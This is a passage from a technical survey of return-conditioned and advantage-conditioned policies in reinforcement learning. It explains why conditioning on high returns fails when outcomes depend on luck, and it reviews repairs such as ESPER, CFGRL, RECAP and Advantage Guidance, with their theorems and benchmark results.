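The result depends heavily on whether we average rewards before or after exponentiating them. If we apply the Bayesian reading of fine-tuning to whole episodes, including luck, we weight each action by the average of its exponentiated reward. A win of 5 then has a weight of about 148, against 2.7 for the safe payment, so the large gamble gets about 95 percent of the probability. Conditioning and fine-tuning match when the model controls the whole output, but here it would also have to control the coin.

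### Which goals can a conditioned policy reach every time?

Paster and colleagues call a goal *consistently achievable* if the policy conditioned on it reaches it every time. They assume that the goal occurs in the data and that the model has learned the conditional frequencies exactly. They then prove that a goal is consistently achievable if and only if

$$p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1})=p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1},\ \text{goal reached})$$

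where both probabilities describe the data. Once you know the starting state and the actions so far, learning that the episode reached the goal must tell you nothing more about how the environment responded.

Asking for a return of 1 fails this test. The small gamble normally wins half the time, but it always wins in the recordings with that return. Selecting these recordings throws out all of the gamble's bad outcomes, as Paster and colleagues explain on their project page, so no policy could produce the recordings that are left.

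In a deterministic environment, every goal in the data passes the test, because the starting state and the actions already determine what happens next. Some goals pass even in an uncertain environment. "Take the safe action" is one, since a policy can fulfill it whatever the coin does. (ESPER, the repair that the same paper proposes, looks for goals of this kind.)

The theorem gives only a pass-or-fail test for goals, so we can't use it to predict how badly a policy will miss a goal that fails. The size of the miss depends partly on how often the data collector chose each action. In the same environment, a request for 1 would succeed every time if the data contained no small gambles. If the data contained one small gamble for every nine safe actions, the conditioned model would gamble about 5 percent of the time and earn about 0.82 on average.

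### Results in three games

Paster and colleagues trained a return-conditioned transformer on this gambling problem and on two larger games, and compared it with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a value-based method. CQL estimates the average return of each action and uses a penalty to lower its estimates for actions the data do not support.

In Connect Four, the opponent had a 20 percent chance of ignoring the rightmost column. In a modified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the agent won by making a tile worth 128. The table gives each method's best performance, averaged over three training runs, with standard deviations in parentheses. The highest possible average is 1 in every task.

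| Task | Return-conditioning | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 (0.24) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| Connect Four | 0.80 (0.07) | 0.61 (0.05) |
| 2048 | 0.57 (0.05) | 0.70 (0.09) |

The gambling result agrees with the theory, because −0.02 is well within one standard deviation of −0.17. But Paster and colleagues designed that task to expose the failure. The gap in 2048 is modest given that there were only three runs, and return-conditioning won at Connect Four. So a value-based method is not automatically better in an uncertain environment, and it can have difficulties in a complicated game.

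The failure still affected play in Connect Four. Paster and colleagues report that the return-conditioned agent sometimes played as if its opponent were about to make a mistake. Its examples of how to win included games won against a blundering opponent. They also found that more training data did not improve the agent, which is what one would expect if the problem lies in the target rather than in the learning.

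### How much luck is too much?

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a bound on how far a conditioned policy can fall short of the return it was asked for. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an episode lasts $H$ steps. Let $f(s)$ be the target return in state $s$. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- *Return coverage.* From every starting state $s_1$, the data-collecting policy earns exactly the requested return with probability at least $\alpha$.
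- *Near determinism.* Each action in each state has a usual reward and a usual next state. The probability that either turns out differently is at most $\varepsilon$.
- *Consistent targets.* After a reward $r$, the target falls by exactly $r$, so that $f(s)=f(s')+r$, where $s'$ is the next state.

If $J(\pi_f)$ is the average return that the conditioned policy earns, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)]-J(\pi_f)\le\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

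In a fully deterministic environment, $\varepsilon$ is zero, so the policy earns, on average, at least the return the operator requests. If the operator also knows the best achievable return from each starting state and requests it, the policy is optimal. The starting state may still vary at random.

The term $\varepsilon/\alpha$ divides the frequency of chance surprises by the frequency of the requested return. If the requested return occurs in 10 percent of one-step episodes and surprises occur in 1 percent, surprises could account for up to a tenth of the examples the policy imitates. If the return occurred in only 1 percent of episodes, surprises could account for all of them. The highest requested returns are usually the rarest, so they are the most likely to be due to luck.

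The guarantee weakens quickly as episodes get longer. For ten-step episodes with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 raises the bound to 12, more than the highest possible return, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything. An actual policy may do far better than the bound, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give examples in which the shortfall matches it up to a constant factor, so no general theorem with these assumptions could give a much tighter bound.

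In one of these examples, asking for a lower return solves the problem. One action always gives a return of 0.9. The other gives 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. A model asked for a return of 1 always chooses the second action and averages 0.1. If asked for 0.9, it always chooses the first.

In another example, no request is good enough. The good action pays 1 with probability 0.9, but the data-collecting policy chooses it only 10 percent of the time. The bad action pays 1 with probability 0.1, and the policy chooses it the other 90 percent of the time. Both pay nothing when they fail. For a request of 1, the formula gives the good action a probability of

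$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1}=\frac{1}{2}$$

The good action succeeds nine times as often as the bad one, but the data contain nine times as many tries of the bad one, so each action accounts for half of the successes. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore picks each action half the time and earns 0.5 on average, although always picking the good action would earn 0.9. The only other return in the data is 0, and asking for it earns about 0.11.

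Conditioning still helps in this case, because plain imitation of the data would average only 0.18. Guidance that squares the likelihood would help further, making the model choose the good action 90 percent of the time and raising the average to 0.82. This works because the return is either 0 or 1, so the action most likely to return 1 also has the best average. In the three-action gambling problem, no amount of guidance fixes a request for 5, because only the large gamble can produce that return.

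### Retraining on the model's own attempts

An agent that can act in its environment could collect new data with its conditioned policy and train again. This works in the gambling problem if every request is for a return of 1. Half of the small gambles fail to return 1 and drop out of the examples for that request, so each round halves the odds of gambling rather than taking the safe action.

Upside-down reinforcement learning also retrains on its own attempts, but for many goals at once. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) proved in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* that the version that learns from separate episodes can fail to reach the best policy, however long it trains.

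Their demonstration has two goals, which we can call left and right, and two actions with the same names. In one very noisy setting, each action reaches the matching goal 60 percent of the time and the other goal 40 percent. Requests are split evenly between the two goals. The best policy always takes the action that matches the requested goal, and it succeeds 60 percent of the time.

Suppose that training starts from this optimal policy. The algorithm labels each attempt with the goal it reached, regardless of the goal requested. Of the attempts that ended on the right, 60 percent used the right action, and 40 percent used the left action and slipped. The next policy learns these proportions. Asked for the right goal, it takes the right action only 60 percent of the time, and its success rate is

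$$0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52$$

Choosing at random would succeed half the time, so one round of training has removed most of the benefit of the optimal policy. Further rounds leave the success rate at 52 percent. ("Diverge" in the title means that the policy moves away from the optimum. It settles on a worse policy rather than changing without limit.)

The general proof applies when two goals need different actions with one step left and every action has some chance of reaching either goal. It assumes unlimited data and perfect fitting, so the update itself causes the failure. Standard reinforcement-learning methods can reach the optimum in the same problem. Štrupl and colleagues note that Schmidhuber originally reserved this procedure for deterministic environments, while later implementations used it in uncertain ones. They acknowledge that those implementations produce useful results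 but leave open when to expect them.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A related error can occur even when nobody requests a return. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates it with two closed boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Recordings of the expert show which box they opened and what was inside, but not what they knew beforehand.

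A model trained on these recordings learns to open each box half the time and to predict that a prize always follows. It makes the same prediction when it picks a box itself, although the true probability of a prize is then one half.

The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the expert knew where it was, but the model chooses without that knowledge, so its own choice is not evidence. Ortega and colleagues call the error of treating it as evidence a *self-delusion*. Avoiding this error requires treating the model's action as an *intervention*, written $do(a)$. An intervention leaves the probabilities of the hidden facts unchanged, and the model updates them only on what it observes afterwards.

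The error can compound over many choices in a row. Ortega and colleagues modeled an expert playing five slot machines, one of which paid off 75 percent of the time and each of the others 25 percent. The expert chose the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. An agent imitated this expert for 20 rounds without knowing which machine was best.

Suppose the agent tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by three. But if the agent also counts its own choice as the expert's, that choice multiplies the odds by six. The odds therefore double, and machine 3 looks better after a loss. In one of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues printed for this method, the agent chose machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although machine 1 was the best. In the three runs where it treated its choices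 as interventions, it tried several machines and then mostly chose machine 1. These few runs illustrate the mechanism but do not measure how often it causes trouble.

Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to goals and returns. Someone chooses the target, so it isn't evidence about the world, but the model's calculation treats it as evidence. In the gambling problem, a request for 5 has the same effect on the model as a reliable report that the large gamble is about to win. Unlike the prize, which is already in its box, the coin has not yet landed, but in both cases the model acts on information that nobody has.

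### Why early tests did not reveal the problem

Most of the standard tests involved little luck. Paster and colleagues describe the main tests for Decision Transformer, simulated walking robots and Atari games, as deterministic or nearly so. In a deterministic environment, an action sequence that earned a high return once will earn it again from the same starting point. The shortest-path demonstration by Chen and colleagues also involved no luck during the walk, because each step through the graph led to the node the model chose.

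On these tests, return-conditioning looked better than CQL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 across nine tests with simulated robots, against 54.2 for CQL. Decision Transformer also scored higher on the Atari game Breakout, 267.5 to 211.1. The ranking reverses on the gambling problem, which a researcher who tested only on robots and Atari would have had little reason to expect.

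The problem may not appear even in an uncertain environment if the data are good. Rawat simulated a shop with random demand and 20 periods to sell 30 units of perishable stock. The data came from a nearly optimal pricing policy. Two return-conditioned models earned 96.3 and 97.0 percent of the best possible average, while CQL and two other cautious value-based methods earned about 92 to 93 percent.

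This result shows that return-conditioning can work well despite luck, but the conditioning contributed very little. A model that imitated the data, with no target return, earned 96.8 percent. When Rawat made the recorded prices almost entirely random, both return-conditioned models fell to 86 percent, while plain imitation stayed above 95 percent. Rawat attributes the drop to a shortage of data near the requested return rather than to luck, but the experiment does not separate the two causes.

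Driving is a more realistic case where the outcome depends on something outside the agent's control. Li, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments*, describe a turn whose result depends on whether a nearby driver is cautious or aggressive. In some recordings of successful turns, the other driver gave way. A model conditioned on success that copies those turns may make the same move in front of a driver who does not give way. Li and colleagues also found that returns over the next 1,000 steps were harder to predict than returns over the next 100. The return for a whole journey therefore depends more on luck than the return for the next stretch of road, which makes it a less reliable target to request.

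### Does this happen in language models?

None of these papers tests a language model conditioned on an outcome such as user approval. Their evidence comes from games, simulations and small decision problems, so their case about language models rests on argument. Ortega and colleagues give the most detailed version, pointing out that a language model's earlier words become part of its context, where it may treat them as evidence from a knowledgeable writer. Their paper opens with an invented conversation in which a fast-food chatbot keeps announcing cheeseburgers after a customer has corrected it.

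The severity of the problem would depend on what the label measures. The star ratings that Keskar and colleagues used as a condition described the review itself, so the writer's luck did not matter much. Luck matters more when users rate advice after following it. Suppose that a bold market forecast is equally likely to be right and get five stars or to be wrong and get one, while a cautious answer always gets four. A model asked for five stars would always make the bold forecast and average three.

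Conditioning on yes-or-no approval is less dangerous. Suppose half of the recorded answers are bold and half are cautious, and users approve 50 percent of the bold ones and 80 percent of the cautious ones. Imitation gets approval 65 percent of the time. Conditioning on approval raises this to about 68 percent, still well short of the 80 percent that cautious answers alone would get. In general, conditioning on approval of a single answer cannot push the approval rate below that of the data, because conditioning weights each answer by its approval rate.

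That reasoning fails if the people who wrote the recorded answers knew something the model does not. Suppose the training data include confident diagnoses by doctors who had examined the patient, and that patients approved all of them. Asking for approval makes confident diagnoses more likely, but the model has not examined anyone, so more of its diagnoses will be wrong. As Ortega and colleagues note, the error shrinks as the context includes more of what the original writer knew. It should be much smaller with a detailed list of symptoms and test results than with a one-line question.

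## What repairs return-conditioning in uncertain environments?

Asking for a high return fails when the return depends partly on luck, because an agent can choose actions that do well on average but cannot choose to be lucky. The main repairs keep the supervised training of return-conditioning but replace the label, changing it from the return an episode happened to earn to an average over chance outcomes. ESPER averages over groups of similar episodes, while advantage-conditioning averages over the possible results of a single action.

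### Averaging over similar episodes

Paster and colleagues introduced ESPER, short for "environment-stochasticity-independent representations". It sorts recorded episodes into clusters, estimates each cluster's average return, and trains a policy conditioned on those averages.

The sorting is the hard part, because a cluster must not collect only the lucky results of an action. A clustering network reads each episode and gives it a label. A second network uses the label to predict the agent's actions, and a third uses it to predict what the environment does next. The training loss favors labels that help predict the actions and penalizes labels that help predict the environment. (With the penalty alone, the clustering network could put every episode in one cluster.)

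In the three-action gambling problem, the penalty would discourage clustering by return, because the label for a return of 5 would reveal that the coin had landed well. Clustering by action reveals nothing about the coin.

Next, another network predicts the return from the cluster label. It minimizes squared error, so its best prediction for each cluster is the average return: −5 for the large gamble, −2.5 for the small one and 1 for the safe action. The last phase is ordinary return-conditioning on these averages. A request for 1 now produces the safe action every time. A request for 5 no longer matches anything in the data, because no behavior averages 5.

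ESPER scored 1.00 on the gambling problem, 0.99 on Connect Four and 0.81 on 2048, each out of 1. It tied with CQL on gambling and otherwise beat both CQL and return-conditioning. Return-conditioning's Connect Four score is unclear because the paper's results table gives 0.80, but according to the text the agent could not average more than 0.2, which is a win rate of 60 percent. ESPER did better in either case, but if 0.2 is right, return-conditioning did worse than CQL at Connect Four rather than better.

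ESPER's results also stayed close to the targets Paster and colleagues set. In Connect Four, the agent could win or lose on request, and in 2048 they could set its win rate anywhere from about 30 to 80 percent. This accuracy is useful when nobody can try out different targets before deployment. In 2048, ESPER came closer to its targets with more data, but return-conditioning did not.

A further experiment supports the explanation based on luck. Paster and colleagues trained several versions of ESPER, each with different settings, on the gambling problem. The versions whose labels helped predict the environment earned less.

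ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, its adversarial training is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and different runs can sort the same data differently. It may also be limited to the best behavior in the recordings. A random agent and an expert collected the data for the game 2048, and the averages ESPER learned matched their two levels of play. This suggests ESPER succeeded mostly by distinguishing the expert's games from the random agent's.

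*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) applies the same principle with a different penalty. It learns a summary of each episode's future and penalizes the summary for containing information about rewards or next states beyond what the history and current action already provide. To use the policy, the program picks a summary with a high estimated average return.

### Comparing actions in the same state

Advantage-conditioning works without clusters by labeling each recorded action with its advantage, which is the action's average return minus the reference policy's average return in the same state.

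Conditioning on advantage solves the two-action problem in which no requested return was good enough. The good action returns 1 with probability 0.9 and the bad one with probability 0.1, but the bad action makes up 90 percent of the data, so the data-collecting policy averages only 0.18. The good action's advantage is therefore 0.9 − 0.18 = +0.72, and the bad action's is 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08. These labels stay the same even when the good action fails or the bad one succeeds. A model asked for a positive advantage therefore always picks the good action and averages 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a model asked for a return of 1.

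The advantage works as a condition because the state and the action determine it completely. Once we know both, the advantage adds no information about what the environment will do. Paster and colleagues proved that a goal must have this property for a conditioned policy to reach it every time.

A positive advantage only means that an action is better than usual. Suppose three actions have average returns of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the reference policy chooses them 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time. Its average return is 0.25, so the second and third actions both have positive advantages. A policy conditioned on a positive advantage chooses only those two, in their original three-to-one ratio, and averages 0.625, although always taking the third action would earn 1.

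The advantage is also calculated as if the reference policy will make every later decision. If the recorded agents usually got lost on a shortcut, the first step onto it has a low advantage, even if a better policy could reach the end. One way to correct this is to collect new data with the improved policy and re-estimate the advantages.

### Why weighting by advantage improves a policy

Frans and colleagues prove that a whole family of advantage-based conditions can only help. Let $A(s,a)$ be the advantage of action $a$ in state $s$, and let $f$ be any function of it that is never negative and never decreases. The new policy is

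$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,f(A(s,a))$$

Its average return is at least as high as the reference policy's. To see why, start with a single state. The reference policy's average advantage there is zero by definition. The new policy's average advantage is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A\,f(A)]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[f(A)]}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(A,\,f(A))}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[f(A)]}$$

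The covariance cannot be negative, because $f$ never assigns a smaller weight to a larger advantage. A standard result in reinforcement learning extends this to whole episodes. If a policy's actions have an average advantage of zero or more in the states it visits, its expected return is at least as high as the reference policy's.

Return-conditioning has no such guarantee, because an action with a higher advantage is not necessarily more likely to produce the exact return requested. In the gambling problem, requesting a return of 5 puts all the weight on the action with the lowest average return.

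If $f$ meets the two requirements, so does $f$ raised to any power $w\ge0$. The guarantee therefore covers every guidance strength, and a user can change the strength while sampling. Suppose that in the two-action problem $f$ gives the good action three times the weight of the bad one:

| Guidance strength $w$ | Probability of the good action | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.30 |
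| 2 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.82 |

Many rival methods fix this trade-off during training, so trying another setting means training another model. Frans and colleagues' version, called CFGRL after classifier-free guidance, needs only one training run.

Their tests with estimated advantages used a yes-or-no label for whether the advantage is at least zero. They acknowledge that the ideal distribution under such a label does not depend on $w$, so the theorem does not explain why tuning $w$ still improved performance.

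CFGRL had the highest average score, or tied for it, on 13 of 17 simulated tasks in a comparison where every method used the same estimated values. The margins varied widely. On one robot-arm task, CFGRL succeeded 50 percent of the time, against 16 percent for the better of two other methods. In one large maze it averaged 75 percent, against 98 percent for two other methods, and its standard deviation over four runs was 43 points.

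Two of the tasks are mazes with teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, so they directly test how well a method handles luck. CFGRL won one of them, with 49 percent against 35 for the next best method, and lost the other, with 19 percent against 38.

When the task is to reach a goal, CFGRL doesn't need to estimate advantages. The likelihood used in conditioning is the probability of reaching the goal after each action, with earlier arrivals counting for more, and this probability already averages over random outcomes. Ordinary goal-conditioning corresponds to $w=1$. Setting $w=3$ raised the average success rate on 17 of 24 tasks and lowered it on 3. For a simple point-shaped agent, success rose from 4 to 30 percent in the largest of four mazes and fell from 46 to 41 percent in the teleporter maze, though that drop is within the variation between runs.

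Guidance also helps with the left-or-right problem that Štrupl and colleagues used, in which one round of retraining lowered the success rate from 60 to 52 percent. With $w=3$, the retrained policy would choose the correct action for the requested goal about 77 percent of the time and succeed about 55 percent of the time. More guidance would bring the success rate closer to 60 percent.

The guarantee assumes exact advantages and exact sampling, and Frans and colleagues tested CFGRL only in simulation.

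### Robots that learn from practice

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), at the company Physical Intelligence, used advantage-conditioning on real robots. Their paper is named after the model, $\pi^*_{0.6}$, which turns camera images and a text instruction into movements of two robot arms. They call the training method RECAP, for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies".

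The condition is a short text label. In the training data, "Advantage: positive" precedes actions whose estimated advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" precedes the others. When the robot is operating, the program always supplies the positive label.

A separate value network estimates the advantages. It uses the camera images to predict how many steps remain before the task succeeds, with a large penalty for failure. During practice on a task, an action gets a high advantage if, 50 steps later, the robot is closer to success than the network had predicted.

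The threshold controls how selective the label is. Amin and colleagues usually set it so that about 40 percent of the robot's practice data counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they lowered the share to about 10 percent. They preferred a stricter threshold to strong guidance because strong guidance could make the robot's movements too aggressive.

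RECAP changes the model's weights as well as its input. In each round, the robots attempt the task, people mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. RECAP then retrains the value network and the robot model on all the data for that task. Both restart from their original pretrained weights, because continuing from the previous round could let them drift. Retraining adds new behaviors that conditioning can then select.

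Amin and colleagues tested the robots on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. On the two hardest tasks, espresso and varied laundry, practice more than doubled throughput (successes per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates reached at least 90 percent on every task except the varied laundry. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of practice without human corrections raised throughput by 50 percent.

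They also tried to remove one specific mistake. They laid a T-shirt flat in a position where the earlier model often folded it wrongly, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centered and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time.

These results measure the whole system, including the extra practice data, so we can't attribute them to the label alone. A comparison with two other training methods on the same data, using T-shirts and shorts, tests the label better. The first, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The second, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), imitates every recorded action but gives more weight to those with higher advantages. RECAP had by far the highest throughput.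 AWR succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly, and PPO stayed stable only with a very tight limit on its updates.

Amin and colleagues argue that the shared data slightly favored AWR and PPO, because better policies had collected it during RECAP's training. That may be true for AWR, but the setup probably put PPO at a disadvantage. PPO normally learns from fresh attempts by the policy it is training, whereas here it had to learn from a fixed set of attempts by other policies. It also needs the probability of each action, which this kind of model does not provide exactly, so Amin and colleagues approximated it. Both methods also started from a version of the model that had not been trained with advantage labels.

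PPO did badly with old data in this comparison, but that doesn't show it would lose with fresh data. Still, fresh data from real robots is slow and expensive to collect, so a method that can learn from old recordings has an advantage.

### When the policy ignores the label

A correct label helps only if it affects the policy's actions. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *ALIGN* that text labels had only a weak effect on a robot's movements. The text first passes through the large language-and-vision part of the model and loses much of its influence before reaching the part that produces actions.

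In one experiment, robots learned to stack bowls and hang a key on a hook from 100 normal demonstrations and 100 containing mistakes and recoveries for each task. The experiment kept the labels the same and changed only how the model received them. With text labels, the robot stacked the bowls in 21 of 30 attempts and hung the key in 12 of 30. With the label fed directly into every layer of the action-producing part of the model, it stacked the bowls in 27 of 30 attempts and hung the key in 17 of 30. With so few attempts, chance could explain some of this difference.

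The full ALIGN method, which also makes its labels in a new way, had success rates of 90 and 57 percent, compared with 57 and 33 percent for the best competing method, which used thresholded scores and text labels. ALIGN's labels measure visible progress rather than true advantages, because they come from a classifier trained to detect whether one camera image was taken well after another in the same demonstration.

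Changing where the label enters may not be enough. In *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, Zhou and Levine took a simple advantage-conditioned policy that already received the label at every layer and compared its training updates under correct labels with those under random ones. The two sets of updates pointed in almost the same direction, so training did little to teach the policy to use the label.

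Changing the requested advantage from low to high altered the finished policy's actions less than half as much as changing the random noise used for sampling. It left the success rate effectively unchanged, and replacing the network with a transformer did not solve the problem.

Zhou and Levine also identified a problem with guidance itself, which would remain even if the policy followed its label perfectly. If the label is the advantage plus some bell-shaped noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, guidance toward a requested value $y$ aims at

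$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{w\,(y-A(s,a))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This penalizes actions for exceeding the request as well as for falling short of it. With $y=1$, $w=1$ and $\sigma=1$, actions with advantages of 0, 1 and 2 get weights of 0.61, 1 and 0.61, so the best action is weighted no more than the worst. Stronger guidance increases the preference for an advantage of exactly 1.

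Their method, Advantage Guidance, combines three remedies.

*Contrastive guidance* compares the policy's predictions for a high request $y_+$ and a low request $y_-$, and exaggerates the difference. The squared terms cancel, which leaves

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w\,(y_+-y_-)}{\sigma^2}\,A(s,a)\right)$$

This is the same tilted distribution that KL-penalized fine-tuning targets, so an action with a higher advantage always gets more weight. With requests of 1 and −1, $w=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$, the three actions get weights of 1, 2.72 and 7.39.

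*Residual training* splits the policy into two networks. One learns to imitate the data without any label. The other learns only the correction that the label requires, so it can't reduce its error by imitating the data and ignoring the label.

A recording usually contains only one action for each state, so it does not show how the action should change when the request changes. *Action imagination* addresses this by sampling seven more actions from the imitation network for each recorded one, estimating their advantages and training on all eight.

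The formula for contrastive guidance predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. In one set of simulations, Zhou and Levine used requests of 1 and −1, $\sigma=0.1$ and $w$ of at least 1. If the formula held exactly, these settings would give an action $e^{200}$ times as much weight as another whose advantage was one standard deviation lower. The formula is exact only for finished actions, and Zhou and Levine apply it to half-denoised ones as an approximation.

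They tested the method on 26 simulated manipulation tasks against eight other methods, using the same value estimates for all of them. The table gives average success rates in percent. EDP is a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the policy toward actions with higher estimated values.

| Tasks | Simple advantage-conditioning | CFGRL | EDP | Advantage Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube Single (5) | 91.8 | 84.9 | 99.0 | 94.9 |
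| Cube Double (5) | 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| Scene (5) | 91.5 | 92.9 | 73.8 | 86.0 |
| Puzzle 3×3 (5) | 2.9 | 1.5 | 63.8 | 79.3 |
| Block Single (1) | 73.5 | 77.9 | 79.5 | 95.9 |
| Block Double (2) | 61.8 | 76.5 | 84.0 | 91.4 |
| Chamber Easy (3) | 46.3 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 73.3 |

Over all 26 tasks, Advantage Guidance succeeded about 71 percent of the time on average, compared with 62 percent for EDP and 49 percent for simple advantage-conditioning. But EDP did better on Cube Single, and both simpler forms of conditioning did better on Scene, mainly because Advantage Guidance succeeded only 38 percent of the time on one task there.

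Another of the compared methods labeled each action with its estimated return instead of its advantage, and it averaged only about 11 percent. An estimated return also averages over luck, so luck probably doesn't explain the low score. The same return can be easy to reach from one state and impossible from another, whereas a positive advantage means "better than usual" in every state.

Most of the improvement on the first four groups of tasks seems to come from the changes in training. Once the policy followed its label, simply requesting a high advantage worked about as well on those tasks as ordinary or contrastive guidance. Contrastive guidance was clearly better on the last three groups, where the data came mostly from near-expert demonstrations and contained fewer examples to support a request for a high advantage.

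Zhou and Levine also compared their method with best-of-N sampling, which needs no conditioning. It draws N actions from the imitation policy and takes the one with the highest estimated value. On the first four groups, Advantage Guidance did better when N was small, but best-of-N did slightly better when N was large. On the demonstration data, Advantage Guidance did better even when N was large. It also used much less computation than best-of-N, even at N = 4. Still, best-of-N did well enough to show that much of the benefit can come from the value estimates alone.

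### How luck gets back in

Advantage-conditioning removes luck only if the advantages are true averages. In practice, they are estimates from recordings in which luck affected the outcomes.

Suppose we estimate each advantage in the two-action problem from a single try, by subtracting 0.18 from the return. Every success then gets +0.82 and every failure gets −0.18, whichever action led to it. Conditioning on a positive advantage is then the same as conditioning on a return of 1, so the model again chooses each action half the time.

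Amin and colleagues used this kind of estimate during pretraining, subtracting the value network's prediction from the return of the whole episode. They acknowledge that it is noisier but report that it worked well with a large and varied dataset. For later practice, they used what happened in the next 50 steps and the value network's prediction for the rest. This averages over luck after those 50 steps, but a careless throw can still get a positive label if the shirt happens to fall flat within them.

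Zhou and Levine trained a network to estimate the average return of each state and action, which is closer to what the theory requires. But the network needs enough data to average over. With only ten recordings of the two-action problem, one of the good action and nine of the bad, there is about a 6 percent chance that the good action fails in its one recording and the bad action succeeds in at least one of its nine. The bad action then appears to have the positive advantage, and a model conditioned on a positive advantage always chooses it. With 100 recordings in the same proportions, this almost never happens.

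Large problems can resemble the case with ten recordings, because a robot rarely sees the same state twice. The network has to average over similar states, and it may also average over states that are not similar. Action imagination makes the method depend more on these estimates, because nobody has tried the imagined actions, so there are no outcomes to check the estimates against. Zhou and Levine leave open how to make the method robust when the estimated advantages are noisy.

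## What happens when the request or the situation lies outside the training data?

A training loss measures a model's performance only on the requests and situations in its data. Many policies can fit that data equally well but behave differently outside it, and which one training produces depends on the network and on the nearest examples. Conditioning and fine-tuning share this weakness. A conditioned model can receive a request that matches no recording, or it may never have learned to use its requests. A fine-tuned model can learn a fact in one form and fail to apply it in another.

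### Returns that nobody earned

An ideal return-conditioned policy chooses each action as often as it occurs among the recordings that passed through the same state and earned the requested return. If there are no such recordings, that frequency is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The training loss doesn't cover this case, so it gives no basis for preferring one action over another.

A request can fall outside the training data when an operator asks for a higher return than any recorded there. This can also happen partway through an ordinary request, because the program raises the target after a loss, and the new target may be impossible to reach from the current state.

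A trained network outputs an action even when the request or situation lies outside its training data. If higher returns go with faster running throughout the data, a network asked for a return slightly above the highest it has seen may run slightly faster. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this kind of generalization by moving a simulated point around a flat arena with a goal in the middle. They recorded random walks that drifted toward one corner, then scored them in three ways. When the score rose gradually toward the goal, return-conditioned policies did well, though not as well as a method that learns values. They did worse when only the goal scored points. The third version added a ring of penalties around the goal. Most walks that reached the goal lost more in the ring than they gained inside it, so the data contained few positive returns, if any, and the return-conditioned policies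 never learned to earn one. Trying six different target returns for Decision Transformer did not solve the problem in these arena tests.

A network can also revert to the most common behavior in the data. In another arena, some recordings went upward from the start and others went from the left side to the goal, but none went from the start to the goal. Given a target return that no recording from the start had earned, a simple return-conditioned network copied the usual first moves, which happened to lead to a place where other recordings continued to the goal. It did almost as well as the value-based methods, but failed once the data also included recordings that went right from the start. Decision Transformer failed even without the extra recordings, because it also takes the history so far as input, and every history that began at the start continued upward past the point where the route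 to the goal turns.

Despite these problems, users of Decision Transformer generally set the first target above the highest possible return, according to Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*. They also note that a target too far off in either direction hurts performance. The obvious precaution is to cap the request at the best return in the data, but this gives up the chance of exceeding that return. A stricter precaution is to drop the target and train the model to imitate only the recordings with the highest returns, such as the top tenth. The implied request is then always within the range of the data, but the model learns nothing from the other nine tenths.

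Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested their simple network with requests for 80, 100 and 120 percent of the maximum return and reported the best result. Someone who has only recordings cannot try out targets in the real environment and would have to guess which one to request.

### How much data a request needs

A return can occur in the data and still be too rare to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a bound on how much average return a policy loses through imperfect training:

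$$J(\pi_f)-J(\hat\pi_f)\le\frac{C}{\alpha}\,H^2\sqrt{2L}$$

Here $\pi_f$ is the ideal conditioned policy, $\hat\pi_f$ is the trained network, and an episode has $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. The other terms are:

- $L$ is the network's average KL divergence from the true action frequencies, over all the states and returns in the data.
- $\alpha$ is a minimum probability, in every state, of earning the return requested there.
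- $C$ limits how many times more often the ideal policy visits any state than the data-collecting policy did.

The bound divides by $\alpha$ because $L$ averages over every return in the data. If only 1 percent of the recordings earned the requested return, a network can make large errors on them while $L$ stays small.

For ten-step episodes with $\alpha=0.1$ and $C=2$, the guarantee keeps the loss below 1 point out of 10 only if $L$ is below about a ten-millionth of a nat. In a related bound for finite data, the error shrinks with only the fourth root of the number of recordings, so halving $\alpha$ requires 16 times as many recordings for the same guarantee. Real networks may need far less data, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues do not know whether the fourth root is the best possible rate.

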